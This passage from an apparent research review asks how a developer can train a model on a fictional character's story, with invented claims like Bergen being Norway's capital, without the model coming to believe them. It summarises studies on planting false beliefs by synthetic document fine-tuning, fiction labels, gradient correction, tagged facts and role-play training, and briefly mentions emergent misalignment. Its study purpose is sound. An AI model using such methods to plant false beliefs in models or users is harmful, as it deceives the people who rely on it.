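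Belief also depended on the quantity of text, and typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The earlier example of 350 rewritings of a 500-word summary comes to fewer than 250,000 tokens, while the two million words needed to match Tang and colleagues' ratio would fall inside the range. Repetition can partly make up for a small set. With the amount of training held constant, far fewer distinct documents were enough for the more plausible claims, but belief in egregious claims weakened. On direct questions, belief in one false claim about programmers' habits fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the team used 2,000 documents many times over instead of 40,000. These figures can only be a rough guide for Marta, because the SDF documents concentrated on one claim and a summary divides its words among many.

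### Putting a label on the story

The obvious precaution is to label the stories as fiction, for example with a line at the top of each summary stating that the events are invented. Slocum and colleagues tested more explicit labels. One was a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

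The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims and had little or no effect on the rest. Yet when the team showed the same kind of model a labelled document and asked whether the document was trustworthy, it easily found the notice and recognised the content as false. Evidently the model did not use the label enough, if at all, when training changed its weights. In Penman's measurements, too, models still absorbed most of the content of labelled documents.

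As with the mention of Marta, a model can have the same loss on labelled summaries whether it gives "Bergen" only after the label or everywhere. For an egregious claim, learning to give it only after the label may change the model less than learning to give it everywhere, because the original model has so much knowledge that supports "Oslo". This explanation would fit the results, but it is a guess.

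The disclaimer experiment suggests that the word "fiction" at the top of Marta's summary would help most with the claim about Oslo and Bergen, and least with the plausible inventions that are harder to notice. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment's notices called the documents false or fake, not stories. Pretraining text contains many novels, reviews and plot summaries, so a model may already have learned to treat text after "a novel by" differently from text after "the statements below are false".

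One informal experiment, posted online, tried to exploit this. The experimenter fine-tuned a model on documents containing a false claim and varied the framing while keeping its length about the same. An outright denial had little effect. The model believed the claim significantly less when the frame attributed the document to a known fiction author or included a credible expert calling the claim false.

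But the experiment used a single claim, and a reader objected that the model might have learned to disbelieve just that claim without learning to respond to the label. The experimenter agreed that this, along with differences in phrasing, explained much of the effect, and had trouble reproducing it with general denials. So attributing a story to an author is worth testing, but the evidence is too weak to rely on yet. It would also be harder to do for a new character, because a model wouldn't associate the name of a writer at a small games company with novels.

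### Telling the model to pretend

One intervention did prevent the model from adopting the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained it on synthetic conversations in which the assistant's answers supported a false claim. Each conversation began with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's first message) that gave the whole false account, labelled it as false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When the team removed the system prompt and ran the usual tests, the trained model showed no belief in the claims, even the plausible ones.

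Both the instruction to pretend and the chat format seem to have been necessary to prevent belief in all the claims. In ordinary documents, the same kind of instruction prevented belief in the egregious claims and weakened belief in the others on the hardest test, in which the model had to choose between the full true and false accounts. In conversations with a notice that the information was false, but no instruction to pretend, only belief in the egregious claims fell.

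Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction switches the model into a role, and that training then changes the role but not the model's usual truthful behaviour. A simpler explanation may be that, with the false account in the system prompt and an instruction to go along with it, the model can probably predict the false answers before any training, so the loss is already low and there is little to change. But the longer disclaimers also summarised the false account and did not protect the plausible claims, so having the account in context is not enough by itself.

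This gives developers a reason to prefer conversations with an explicit role over labelled summaries. The system prompt might tell the model to play Marta, who lives in a world where Bergen is the capital, and the model would reply as her. But the protection worked because the model did not retain the false account once the prompt was removed. It may also fail to retain the account of Marta's life, which the developer did want in the weights. The experiment doesn't show whether a short instruction such as "You are Marta" would bring the story back without the full account in the prompt.

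### Famous characters and new ones

A model's training data already includes many books, articles and discussions about Sherlock Holmes, most of which make it clear that he is fictional, but nothing about Marta. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that this difference matters.

They tested 21 open models on true statements about city locations, medical treatments and the meanings of words. Each model judged whether a statement was true, false or neither, first on its own and then after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists came from well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names made up for the study, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The team counted how many of the true statements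 that a model had accepted at first it no longer called true. The figures are medians across the models, in per cent:

| List before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction | 27 | 34 |
| Well-known fiction, only statements true in their stories | 17 | 29 |
| New inventions, spelled like real names and words | 51 | 49 |
| New inventions, spelled like fictional ones | 53 | 67 |

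Newly invented material unsettled the models' judgements about real cities far more than familiar fiction did. This might be because models have learned to keep familiar fiction apart from the real world, or because a hundred lines of strange names make "neither" a more likely answer to whatever comes next, or both. In a parallel test, Dies and colleagues relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained a truth probe on the new labels, and checked which real truths it still accepted. The losses were below 8 per cent in every subject, and the gap between familiar and new material was less consistent.

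None of this involved training a model on the fiction, so the lists could only affect the answers that followed them. Marta's story is also less strange than Norminsk, because it is set in a real country. Even so, the study gives developers reason not to assume that a method tested on Sherlock Holmes will work as well for an original character.

### What happens to "Bergen is Norway's capital"

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) comes very close to the sentence in Marta's summary. Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models in the same way on the true capitals. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time.

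The team then tested whether the false capitals affected decisions, using a game called Guess the Capital. A simple program with no geographic information picks a country's capital from eight city cards. It sends the trained model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The training text never mentions the game. The program's rule is fixed, so any change in its choices must come from the model's answers.

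The false capital won only slightly more often than it did with the matching models, by between 1.7 and 14.4 percentage points. These four models cover the range, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | False capital, asked directly | False card, true training | False card, false training | Correct card, true training | Correct card, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
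| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

Part of the gap comes from the design of the game. Only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false card can beat the true one only if at least three of those answers favour it, or two with a tie-break, so a single wrong answer isn't enough. But the gap is already present in the individual answers, before the program counts them. On a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4 per cent of the time, which is well above the 27 to 29 per cent for models with true training but still far from 100.

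Slocum and colleagues' comparison of paraphrases with varied documents helps to explain this. Repeating a claim in similar sentences was enough to change answers to direct questions, but the claim affected indirect tasks mainly when the documents were varied. Tian and Rizoiu trained on short, uniform statements. If Marta's developer does much the same, the assistant may answer "Bergen" when asked for the capital and still send most visitors to the parliament in Oslo. That is a shallower failure than belief, but users are most likely to ask the direct question.

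A single summary supplies far fewer than 1,000 statements. Even 350 rewritings that each mention the capital once would fall short of the 500 statements per country that Tian and Rizoiu used in another run. In that run, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each, but the training still affected those cases. For the larger model, they accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. By comparison, two models with true training differed in this way in only one or two games on average. So an assistant that correctly answers "Oslo" may already be less reliable on questions that depend on that fact.

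The training also caused errors other than the false answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of correct cards fell by 26.4 percentage points, but the false capital gained only 10.3. The rest went to cities unrelated to the training. This can happen when some of a model's answers fit Oslo and others fit Bergen, because the best match for the whole set can be Stockholm.

Tian and Rizoiu similarly found that a model trained on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 often repeated a false claim without the number that came with it. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, but only 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. After training, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of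 the 15 gave the number 183. A model trained on Marta's story could likewise stop naming Bergen as the capital but still describe it as the place where Norway's government meets, and a test that searches for one wrong word would miss this.

Correcting the fact afterwards may not undo the damage. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on false statements in place of the true ones and trained them further on the true capitals. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons, but in the game they picked the correct card only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models trained on true statements throughout scored 88.4 per cent after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones in the original training, accuracy was also much higher, at 88.8 per cent before correction and 82.7 per cent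 after. The 10.8 per cent figure comes from three runs of one model, so it may not be typical. Still, it suggests that a developer should keep true statements in the training mix from the start, and should test any later repair with questions that require the model to use the answer.

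## Training methods that keep fiction marked as fiction

Fiction labels in training documents do little to keep a model from asserting a story's claims afterwards. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained models on documents with strongly worded labels before and after the text, and found that the models identified the claims as fictional only about 9 per cent of the time. Penman suggests this may be because the labels are short and the documents are long.

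Penman's solution leaves the documents unlabelled and changes the gradient, which is the list of weight changes that would make the training text more likely. A separately trained module called Goggles adds a correction to the gradient. This is meant to teach an adapter that the Skarv lighthouse and its keeper are fictional at the same time as it learns who the keeper is.

### How the Goggles module works

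The module consists of small networks, one for each place where a LoRA adapter modifies the model. Each network takes three inputs for every token: the activations entering the adapter, the gradient arriving at its output, and what the adapter currently outputs. From these it computes a correction r̂, and training step k becomes

$$\phi_k = \text{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + \hat{r}_k)$$

Here φ is the adapter's weights, g is the ordinary gradient from the documents, and Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes. After training, the developer removes the module and keeps the adapter, which works like any other.

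Penman first trained the module, using one training loop inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training, except that the module corrects each gradient. It trains a new adapter for Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on documents about an invented subject. The outer loop tests that adapter with questions, compares its answers with a teacher's, and adjusts the module so that the next adapter's answers will be closer to the teacher's.

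The teacher is the unmodified Qwen3-8B. Its prompt states that the document is fictional, gives both the false claim and the real fact, and includes the source paragraph. The prompt also instructs the teacher to answer as if from memory. When asked about Crysolene-7, an invented material, the teacher replies that the material does not exist, then gives its supposed strength and the name of its fictional discoverer. The model in the inner loop receives only the question.

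The outer loop's loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_s \left[\text{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\, \text{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\right]$$

The module's weights are ψ, and s marks the points in the inner loop where Penman tested the adapter. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The claim part uses questions about the documents. The locality part uses unrelated questions from public collections, which the model should answer as it did before training. Without the locality part, the module could reduce its loss by making the model call everything fictional. Penman weighted the two parts equally by setting λ to 1.

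To adjust the module, the software has to trace how a correction at one step affects answers many steps later. Tracing hundreds of steps would take too much memory, so Penman traced two stretches of three steps from each group of 20. The inner runs began at 20 steps and gradually lengthened to as many as 300. This increase was essential, because a module trained only on 20-step runs damaged the model so badly in longer ones that its score on a hard science test fell to 0.04.

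The module's training set covered about 4,000 generated subjects and included four larger sets of documents from earlier research on labels. Some subjects were false claims about real things, like the one about Norway's capital, and others were things that do not exist, like Marta's lighthouse.

### What the module achieved

Penman then tested the module on new subjects. It trained a new adapter for each of 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities from 50 different fields, using 20 steps on one dense paragraph and five paraphrases. This is about what a developer would have after summarizing Marta's story and rewording the summary a few times. Two longer tests each used about 10,000 documents, mixed with an equal amount of general text. One set was about the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other was about an invented dentist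 in Portland.

The first four columns of figures in the table show the share of answers that treated the invented content as false. The last two show test scores after training on the Sheeran documents. The tests are TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | Novelists | Mixed entities | Sheeran | Dentist | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
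|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | – | – | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Unlabelled documents | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Labelled documents | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Goggles, named source | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| In-context distillation | – | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

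Labelling the documents made no difference for the novelists, but the module raised the share from 0.01 to 0.89 without any label in the text. The module did not measurably lower the general scores, which have a margin of error of about 0.03 for TruthfulQA and 0.07 for GPQA.

Penman also checked whether the model began to doubt real facts related to the invented subjects. Its answers drifted by 0.003 after ordinary training and by 0.007 after training with the "fictional" module, which is practically the same. This suggests the model may still believe the true statement in Marta's summary that Bergen lies on the west coast. But Penman's questions covered facts surrounding each subject, and the model might be more likely to doubt a true sentence inside the story itself.

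In the "named source" version, the teacher attributed the documents to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The trained model mentioned this source in 79 per cent of the answers in which it rejected the dentist's story, and never on neutral questions. Its answers about surrounding real facts drifted a little more, by 0.033, entirely on questions about whether something was real. Marta's developer could write a similar frame that names her story. The assistant might then say that the capital is Oslo, but that it is Bergen in the story about Marta, which is more useful than only calling the claim fictional.

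However, these scores count rejections and don't show how much of the content the model remembers. A model that had forgotten the story and denied everything would also score well. Penman's example answers do keep the details, which an assistant needs to discuss the story. For the novelists and mixed entities, the judge was also the original Qwen3-8B, a fairly weak model for the job.

Penman also did not have any of these models play a character. A model playing Marta should tell a visitor that she keeps the light at Skarv, but a model trained to treat her as fictional might interrupt the scene to say that she is fictional. A teacher that answers in character whenever the prompt names Marta could prevent this, but answering in character would be a new frame and would need a new module.

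Each module works with only one frame, one base model and one adapter configuration, and takes about 190 GPU-hours to train (12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips). Penman tried the method only with adapters on one 8B model. The frame also fails to take effect if later training uses a lower learning rate (smaller steps) than the module's own training did, although it persisted in the Sheeran and dentist runs, which used a tenth of the module's rate. The number of steps therefore probably matters as well.

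Nearly all of the resulting adapters' effect was in a single direction, and their strongest component was about 12 times as large as in an adapter trained without the module. Capping the size of this component barely changed the results, and Penman recommends doing so by default.

### Learning from a teacher that knows the text is fiction

In-context distillation gets a similar result without a special module. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes a teacher and a student that start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. Training transfers the effect of the teacher's longer prompt into the student's weights.

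Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RoDeL*, set out the usual steps for a document. A language model writes questions about it, and the teacher answers them with the document in its prompt. A new adapter then trains to produce the same answers without the document. One common form of the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sum_l \log p_{\text{student}}(y_{j,l} \mid q_j,\, y_{j,<l})$$

where y_j is the teacher's answer to question q_j, l counts the tokens in that answer, and N is the total number of answer tokens. This is the same calculation as in ordinary training, but the text is different. If the teacher's prompt also states that the document is fiction, the answers include that fact, and the student has to predict it. A model training on a labelled summary can predict almost all of the story without using the label, which may be why distillation succeeds where labels fail.

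Penman combined this with ordinary training on the documents:

$$L = L_{\text{documents}} + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

The KL term compares the student with a teacher whose prompt includes the fiction notice. Setting β to 0.5, 1 or 2 made little difference. The method did as well as Goggles on the Sheeran claim and better on the dentist claim, with no measurable drop in general test scores. Penman did not run it on the novelists and mixed entities, because those 74 subjects would have needed about 1,000 new questions, with teacher answers for each.

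That is only about 14 questions per subject. For a developer with one character, writing them is far less work than training a module for 190 GPU-hours, so distillation is the better choice. Goggles is worth considering for a company that constantly adds new stories and can use the same module for all of them.

Distillation doesn't guarantee that the student learns the whole document. Yan and colleagues compared plain distillation with a method that also trains the teacher to write more useful answers and the student to make better use of what its adapter holds. With a 4-billion-weight model, their best version scored 20.8 percentage points higher on questions about new documents like those in its training, and 17.7 points higher on other kinds of document. Plain distillation had evidently left much of the material unused. None of this work involved fiction, but it suggests checking both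 that the assistant still knows the details of Marta's story and that it knows whether they are real.

The method could also teach the student to answer as Marta when prompted to be her and to treat her story as fiction otherwise. The developer would give two teachers the summary, telling one to answer as Marta and the other that the summary is fiction. The student would train on the first teacher's answers with only "You are Marta" in its prompt, and on the second teacher's answers with no character prompt. This is a natural extension of distillation, but neither Penman nor Yan and colleagues tested it.

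### Tying false facts to a tag

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single research model that would believe any fact they put in its prompt, so that researchers could study how a model behaves under a false belief without training a new model for each belief. They adapted synthetic document fine-tuning by placing a system prompt before each training document, with the document's central claim inside a tag marked "facts". The loss covered the document but not the tag.

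The main version used 1,025 facts, most with about 500 documents each. Some of the documents supported true facts, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. Ordinary conversations made up 5.6 per cent of the examples. In these, the tag was missing, was empty or held an irrelevant fact, and the training target was the original model's answer.

Sutradhar and Roger then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often Qwen3-8B acted on them without mentioning the tag as its source. On simple questions, it did this 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. On estimates and questions about consequences, the model came close to models trained on thousands of documents about one fact, except when the fact was an event after its knowledge cutoff, in which case it tended to say that the information came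 from its prompt.

The model's answers without the tag matter more to Marta's developer. At the lowest learning rate the team tried, belief in the false facts without the tag stayed at the original model's level. Doubling or quadrupling the rate raised belief without the tag but not with it. Including ordinary conversations in the training was just as important. When the team trained only on documents, belief without the tag reached 0.56 at the lowest rate and 0.77 at the highest.

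The tag alone does not confine a fact to tagged text. The ordinary conversations help, because a model that outputs "Bergen" with or without the tag has a higher loss on them.

The conditional model was also better at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 invented things existed. The invented ones, such as the Ondari River, were unrelated to the training.

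| Model | Average probability of "real", for real things | Average probability of "real", for invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact, no tag | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Trained on many facts, with tags | 0.958 | 0.116 |

The gap between the two averages fell from 0.938 in the original model to 0.620 after training on one false fact, but only to 0.842 when the training used tags. Training on thousands of confident documents about one false claim made the models more likely to accept other invented claims, though the effect was much smaller for famous fiction such as Hogwarts. If story training does the same, an assistant trained on Marta's lighthouse might confirm that imaginary lighthouses exist, including ones that appear in no story.

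### Why the belief gives way under challenge

Sutradhar and Roger asked the model about a tagged fact, then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. The original model asserted the fact and kept to it in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 per cent. This rose to 55 per cent after an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that used the fact without mentioning the tag. Models trained on only one fact kept to it more often. The 53 per cent of conversations in which the trained model failed, before the extra stage, include some in which it never asserted the fact.

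The experiment doesn't establish why the model backs down when a user corrects it, but most likely it has learned to act on the tag without storing the particular fact. The correction then contradicts only a single sentence in the prompt and agrees with what the model originally knew. By contrast, the Kansas model in Slocum and colleagues' experiment had trained on thousands of documents and could defend its false result with details from them. The largest model Sutradhar and Roger tried, with 27 billion weights, also fits this explanation. It went along with about 90 per cent of the facts, but at most 20 per cent of the time without citing the prompt.

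A model that internally represented the fact as false might also back down, but the team found little evidence of this. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". At the end of the tag, the original model scored 0.534 for false facts, while the trained model scored 0.013, about the same as for true ones. Before reinforcement learning, the score also didn't predict which facts the model would defend.

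Giving way when challenged is a weakness in a character, because players argue with characters. A visitor who keeps insisting on Oslo might persuade Marta to abandon the facts of her own world. The same readiness to accept a correction would be welcome in the assistant.

### Could a character prompt do the job of the tag?

Marta's developer could put her whole summary in such a tag. Sutradhar and Roger found that models acted on false facts more when the facts were in a narrative style, which is promising for a story. But the summary would take up room in every conversation, which training on it was supposed to avoid. The team also regard their method as a research tool, not for use in deployed models.

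A developer would more likely want the prompt "You are Marta" to make the model recall facts stored in its weights. This is harder than what the experiment tested, because the tag there contained the fact itself. With only a name in the prompt, the model has to store the story and also keep it out of other conversations. Slocum and colleagues put a generic tag before their documents, which made models less likely to raise a planted claim unprompted but barely weakened their belief in it.

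*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that adding a similar tag to the documents reduced one Qwen3-14B model's score for a trained trait called "contextual optimism" from 41.2 to 11.6, while the untrained model scored 0.2. Running the same adapter at one and a half times its normal strength raised the score to 54.2, which shows that the tag had weakened the trait's expression without removing the trait from the weights.

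Tying facts to an actual prompt has worked better. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) placed the prompts from their own tests in front of training documents. This did more than anything else they tried to make models use the planted facts. But some models began to give answers that resembled web documents and became much worse chat assistants, and Højmark and Scheurer largely gave up the technique. The same could happen if a developer put "You are Marta" in front of plain summaries, since the model would learn to follow that prompt with a summary rather than a reply in her voice.

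Conversations avoid that mismatch. The most promising design is therefore to train on Marta's replies after her prompt, mixed with ordinary conversations that have no character prompt and use the original model's answers. In some of those, the user should ask about Norway and scurvy. The learning rate should be low, and the developer should check the assistant's answers without the prompt throughout training. The evidence makes this design reasonable to try, but the support for each part comes from a different experiment.

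### A separate adapter for each character

An older approach keeps characters apart by giving each one its own weights. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Neeko*, divided a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B into blocks, one per character. If each block has rank p, character k uses only these parts of the two matrices:

$$B_k = B[:,\,(k-1)p : kp], \qquad A_k = A[(k-1)p : kp,\,:]$$

In Neeko, training one character changes only that character's block. When a user asks for a character, a small gating network compares the request with stored profiles and activates the block for the closest match. It picked the right block every time for characters it had been trained on. For a new character, Neeko can train another block or, when there is little material, blend the existing ones.

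The separation brought only modest benefits. A language model scored Neeko 5.87 for switching characters during a conversation without carrying traits over, compared with 5.83 for one adapter shared by all the characters. Neeko also scored slightly higher on knowledge of the real world, at 6.15 against 6.04. Its clearest advantage was that it took about 14 gigabytes of memory, compared with 108 for training a full model for each character.

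Neeko keeps one character's training from overwriting another's, but it doesn't mark anything inside a block as fiction. While Marta's block is active, nothing in the design distinguishes her fictional lighthouse from the real location of Bergen, or her beliefs about scurvy from its actual cause. Yu and colleagues scored real-world knowledge while the model was playing characters, but did not check whether it could identify afterwards which parts of a story were invented. The gate always chooses a character, so a developer would need to add a rule for loading no block when the user wants the ordinary assistant.

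Later systems differ in how much of an adapter the characters share. *HyCoRA* (2025) combines a shared component with one that a second network generates for each character, because the features of different characters can interfere in a fully shared adapter. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) lists several systems that generate an adapter from a written profile and offers this as an option for saving space in the prompt, but its main method still puts the character's description there.

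An adapter also has to be able to learn the story's facts. Kuaishou's developers abandoned LoRA for their game characters because, according to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, it learned dialogue format easily but very little world knowledge. Slocum and colleagues, however, planted false beliefs with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, by training them ten times on 40,000 documents. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Slocum and colleagues used all that text to teach a single claim, while a game character needs many facts that may each appear only a few times.

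Switching off Marta's adapter still restores the original assistant exactly, which no other method here guarantees. But a player who has been talking to Marta might ask, as a worried parent, what really causes scurvy. Then either the software has to detect that the question is about the real world and unload the adapter, or the adapter must have learned that the story is fiction.

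## Whether a model that plays a character shares the character's beliefs

Suppose a player asks Marta, a character the model plays, what causes scurvy, and the model answers in her voice that sea air does. The model may only be saying what Marta would say, or it may have come to treat the claim as true. The difference matters when the player argues with her or asks a question that depends on the cause, such as what food a ship should carry.

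*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared four ways of making a model play a historical figure and measured how much each changed what the model treats as true. The study used historical figures because the mistaken beliefs of Darwin's time are on record, whereas it's hard to say what an invented villain like Voldemort believes.

### Beliefs of the character's time

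The team used ten real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 short statements of every kind the team needed. These are examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An invisible aether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

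The team's main comparison is between false statements that the character believes and false statements on the same topics that the character rejects. Darwin's belief in the aether and Marta's idea about scurvy are examples of the first kind. The claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, which Darwin would reject, is an example of the second. If training made a model more willing to accept both kinds, the model would only have become more credulous. If the Darwin model became more willing to accept only the first kind, it would be picking up Darwin's beliefs in particular.

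The team also prepared material for ten fictional characters, including Sherlock Holmes and Gandalf, but the main results cover only the historical personas. Unlike Marta, most of these historical figures appear in pretraining text, so models have already learned a good deal about what those figures believed.

### Prompts, examples and 300 answers

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The lightest method was a system prompt describing the person's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. The second method put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life before the conversation, without naming the person. The third was supervised fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.

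All 15 personas answered the same 300 questions, such as whether people can truly change or which smell brings back a memory (Darwin's answer was the damp vegetation of Brazil). Most answers therefore probably taught the model a voice and a life story, and few would have stated the scientific errors of the period.

The prompt and SFT both produced convincing characters. When asked for a name, birthplace and similar details, the model answered as the persona 100 per cent of the time with the prompt and 98.4 per cent after SFT. A judge model rated how fully the answers to open-ended questions were in character, from 0 to 100, and gave SFT 86.8 and the prompt 59.0. The examples worked less well, with 50.4 per cent on the personal details and 30.4 on the open-ended questions, and they often failed completely for obscure people.

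### Open Character Training, step by step

The fourth and most intensive method was Open Character Training. Maiya and colleagues designed it and tested it on 11 assistant styles in models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Sturgeon and colleagues applied it to the historical personas and to a much larger model.

The developer starts by writing a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character. Marta's might include "I keep the light at Skarv and have little patience for visitors" and "I know that sea air brings on scurvy."

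A teacher model then answers a large set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The student, which is the model in training, answers the same prompts without it. This gives pairs of answers, one in character and one plain. The student trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

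Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the teacher's in-character answer, and y⁻ is the student's own plain answer. The student's current probability for an answer is p, and its probability before this training is p₀. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls when the in-character answer becomes more likely or the plain answer becomes less likely. Ordinary SFT has no term for the plain answer.

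In the last stage, the student writes its own training text. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten self-reflection prompts, such as a request for an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and collected 1,000 responses to each. They also had it hold 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself playing the same character. They then trained the student on all 12,000 texts by SFT and merged the adapters from the two training stages.

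Training on the self-written text made the character more persistent. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user asked for more, and the trained model wrote the second reply. A classifier then predicted the intended character from the second reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 after the preference stage alone and 0.95 after the full pipeline.

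### A scale from false to true

To measure what the models treated as true, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing collection. A probe's raw scores shift with the chat format and with further training, so the team rescaled them for each model:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

A statement's raw score, s, is rescaled using the average scores of known false and known true statements, so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If false statements average −2 and true ones 3, a raw score of 0 becomes 0.4. Fine-tuning can also change which pattern in the activations separates true statements from false ones, so the team trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

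The team ran two tests of behaviour, both adapted from Slocum and colleagues' work on planted claims. In the first, they inserted a false belief as the model's own previous reply and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the next reply maintained the claim. In the second, the follow-up was a question whose answer depended on the claim. The fine-tuned models still had the persona prompt, so the results describe a model that is playing the character.

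### What the training changed

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is a comparison with a model trained on harmful medical advice.

| Training | Shift on the truth scale | Claims defended (%) | Claims reasoned from (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

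SFT produced the most convincing character of the three lighter methods and hardly changed what the model treated as true. The era's false beliefs ended at 0.43 on the scale, and its correct ones at 0.86. When challenged, the model usually withdrew the false belief, often while staying in character. Sturgeon and colleagues give the example of a model playing Darwin, who asserts that the aether carries light, then admits that he is no physicist and should not have sounded so certain.

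That reply is also in character, because the persona prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. A low rate of defence can therefore partly reflect a character's temperament. Temperament can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT models defended 64.9 per cent of the personas' true claims against the same challenge. They defended only 0.5 per cent of the false claims that the personas would have rejected, so the little commitment that SFT created was specific to the character.

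After Open Character Training, the model defended most of the character's false beliefs and usually reasoned from them, but it defended 13.5 per cent of the matched false claims that the character would have rejected. It also denied modern facts, which the character could not have known, 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The smaller Qwen 3 8B followed the same pattern, defending 17.3 per cent of the era's beliefs after supervised fine-tuning and 41.6 per cent after Open Character Training.

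The preference stage may explain the denials, although the experiments did not test this. When a question involves modern science, the student's plain answer will often contain the modern fact, and DPO directly lowers the probability of that answer.

Training on harmful medical advice can make a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The comparison model's training was about medicine, but its 0.28 shift was for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Its truth scale moved more than with any method designed to make a model play a historical figure, although it was not playing one. The percentages cover false claims on 13 subjects.

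The amount of training does not explain that difference. The team trained one Llama model on 4,000 in-character answers for Ada Lovelace and another on 7,049, matching the number of examples and the settings used for the harmful advice. These models defended 1.7 and 3.3 per cent of her era's beliefs.

### What the probe may be measuring

The shift of 0.124 is not quite comparable with the 0.05 for SFT, because elsewhere in the paper 0.124 is the gap between the change for claims the character believed and the change for claims the character rejected, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, this gap is 0.201 for Open Character Training and close to zero for SFT, which supports the order in the table. But the 0.201 falls to 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, and rises to 0.39 with that probe's direction and a scale reset for the trained model. The gap was positive on average in each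 case, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

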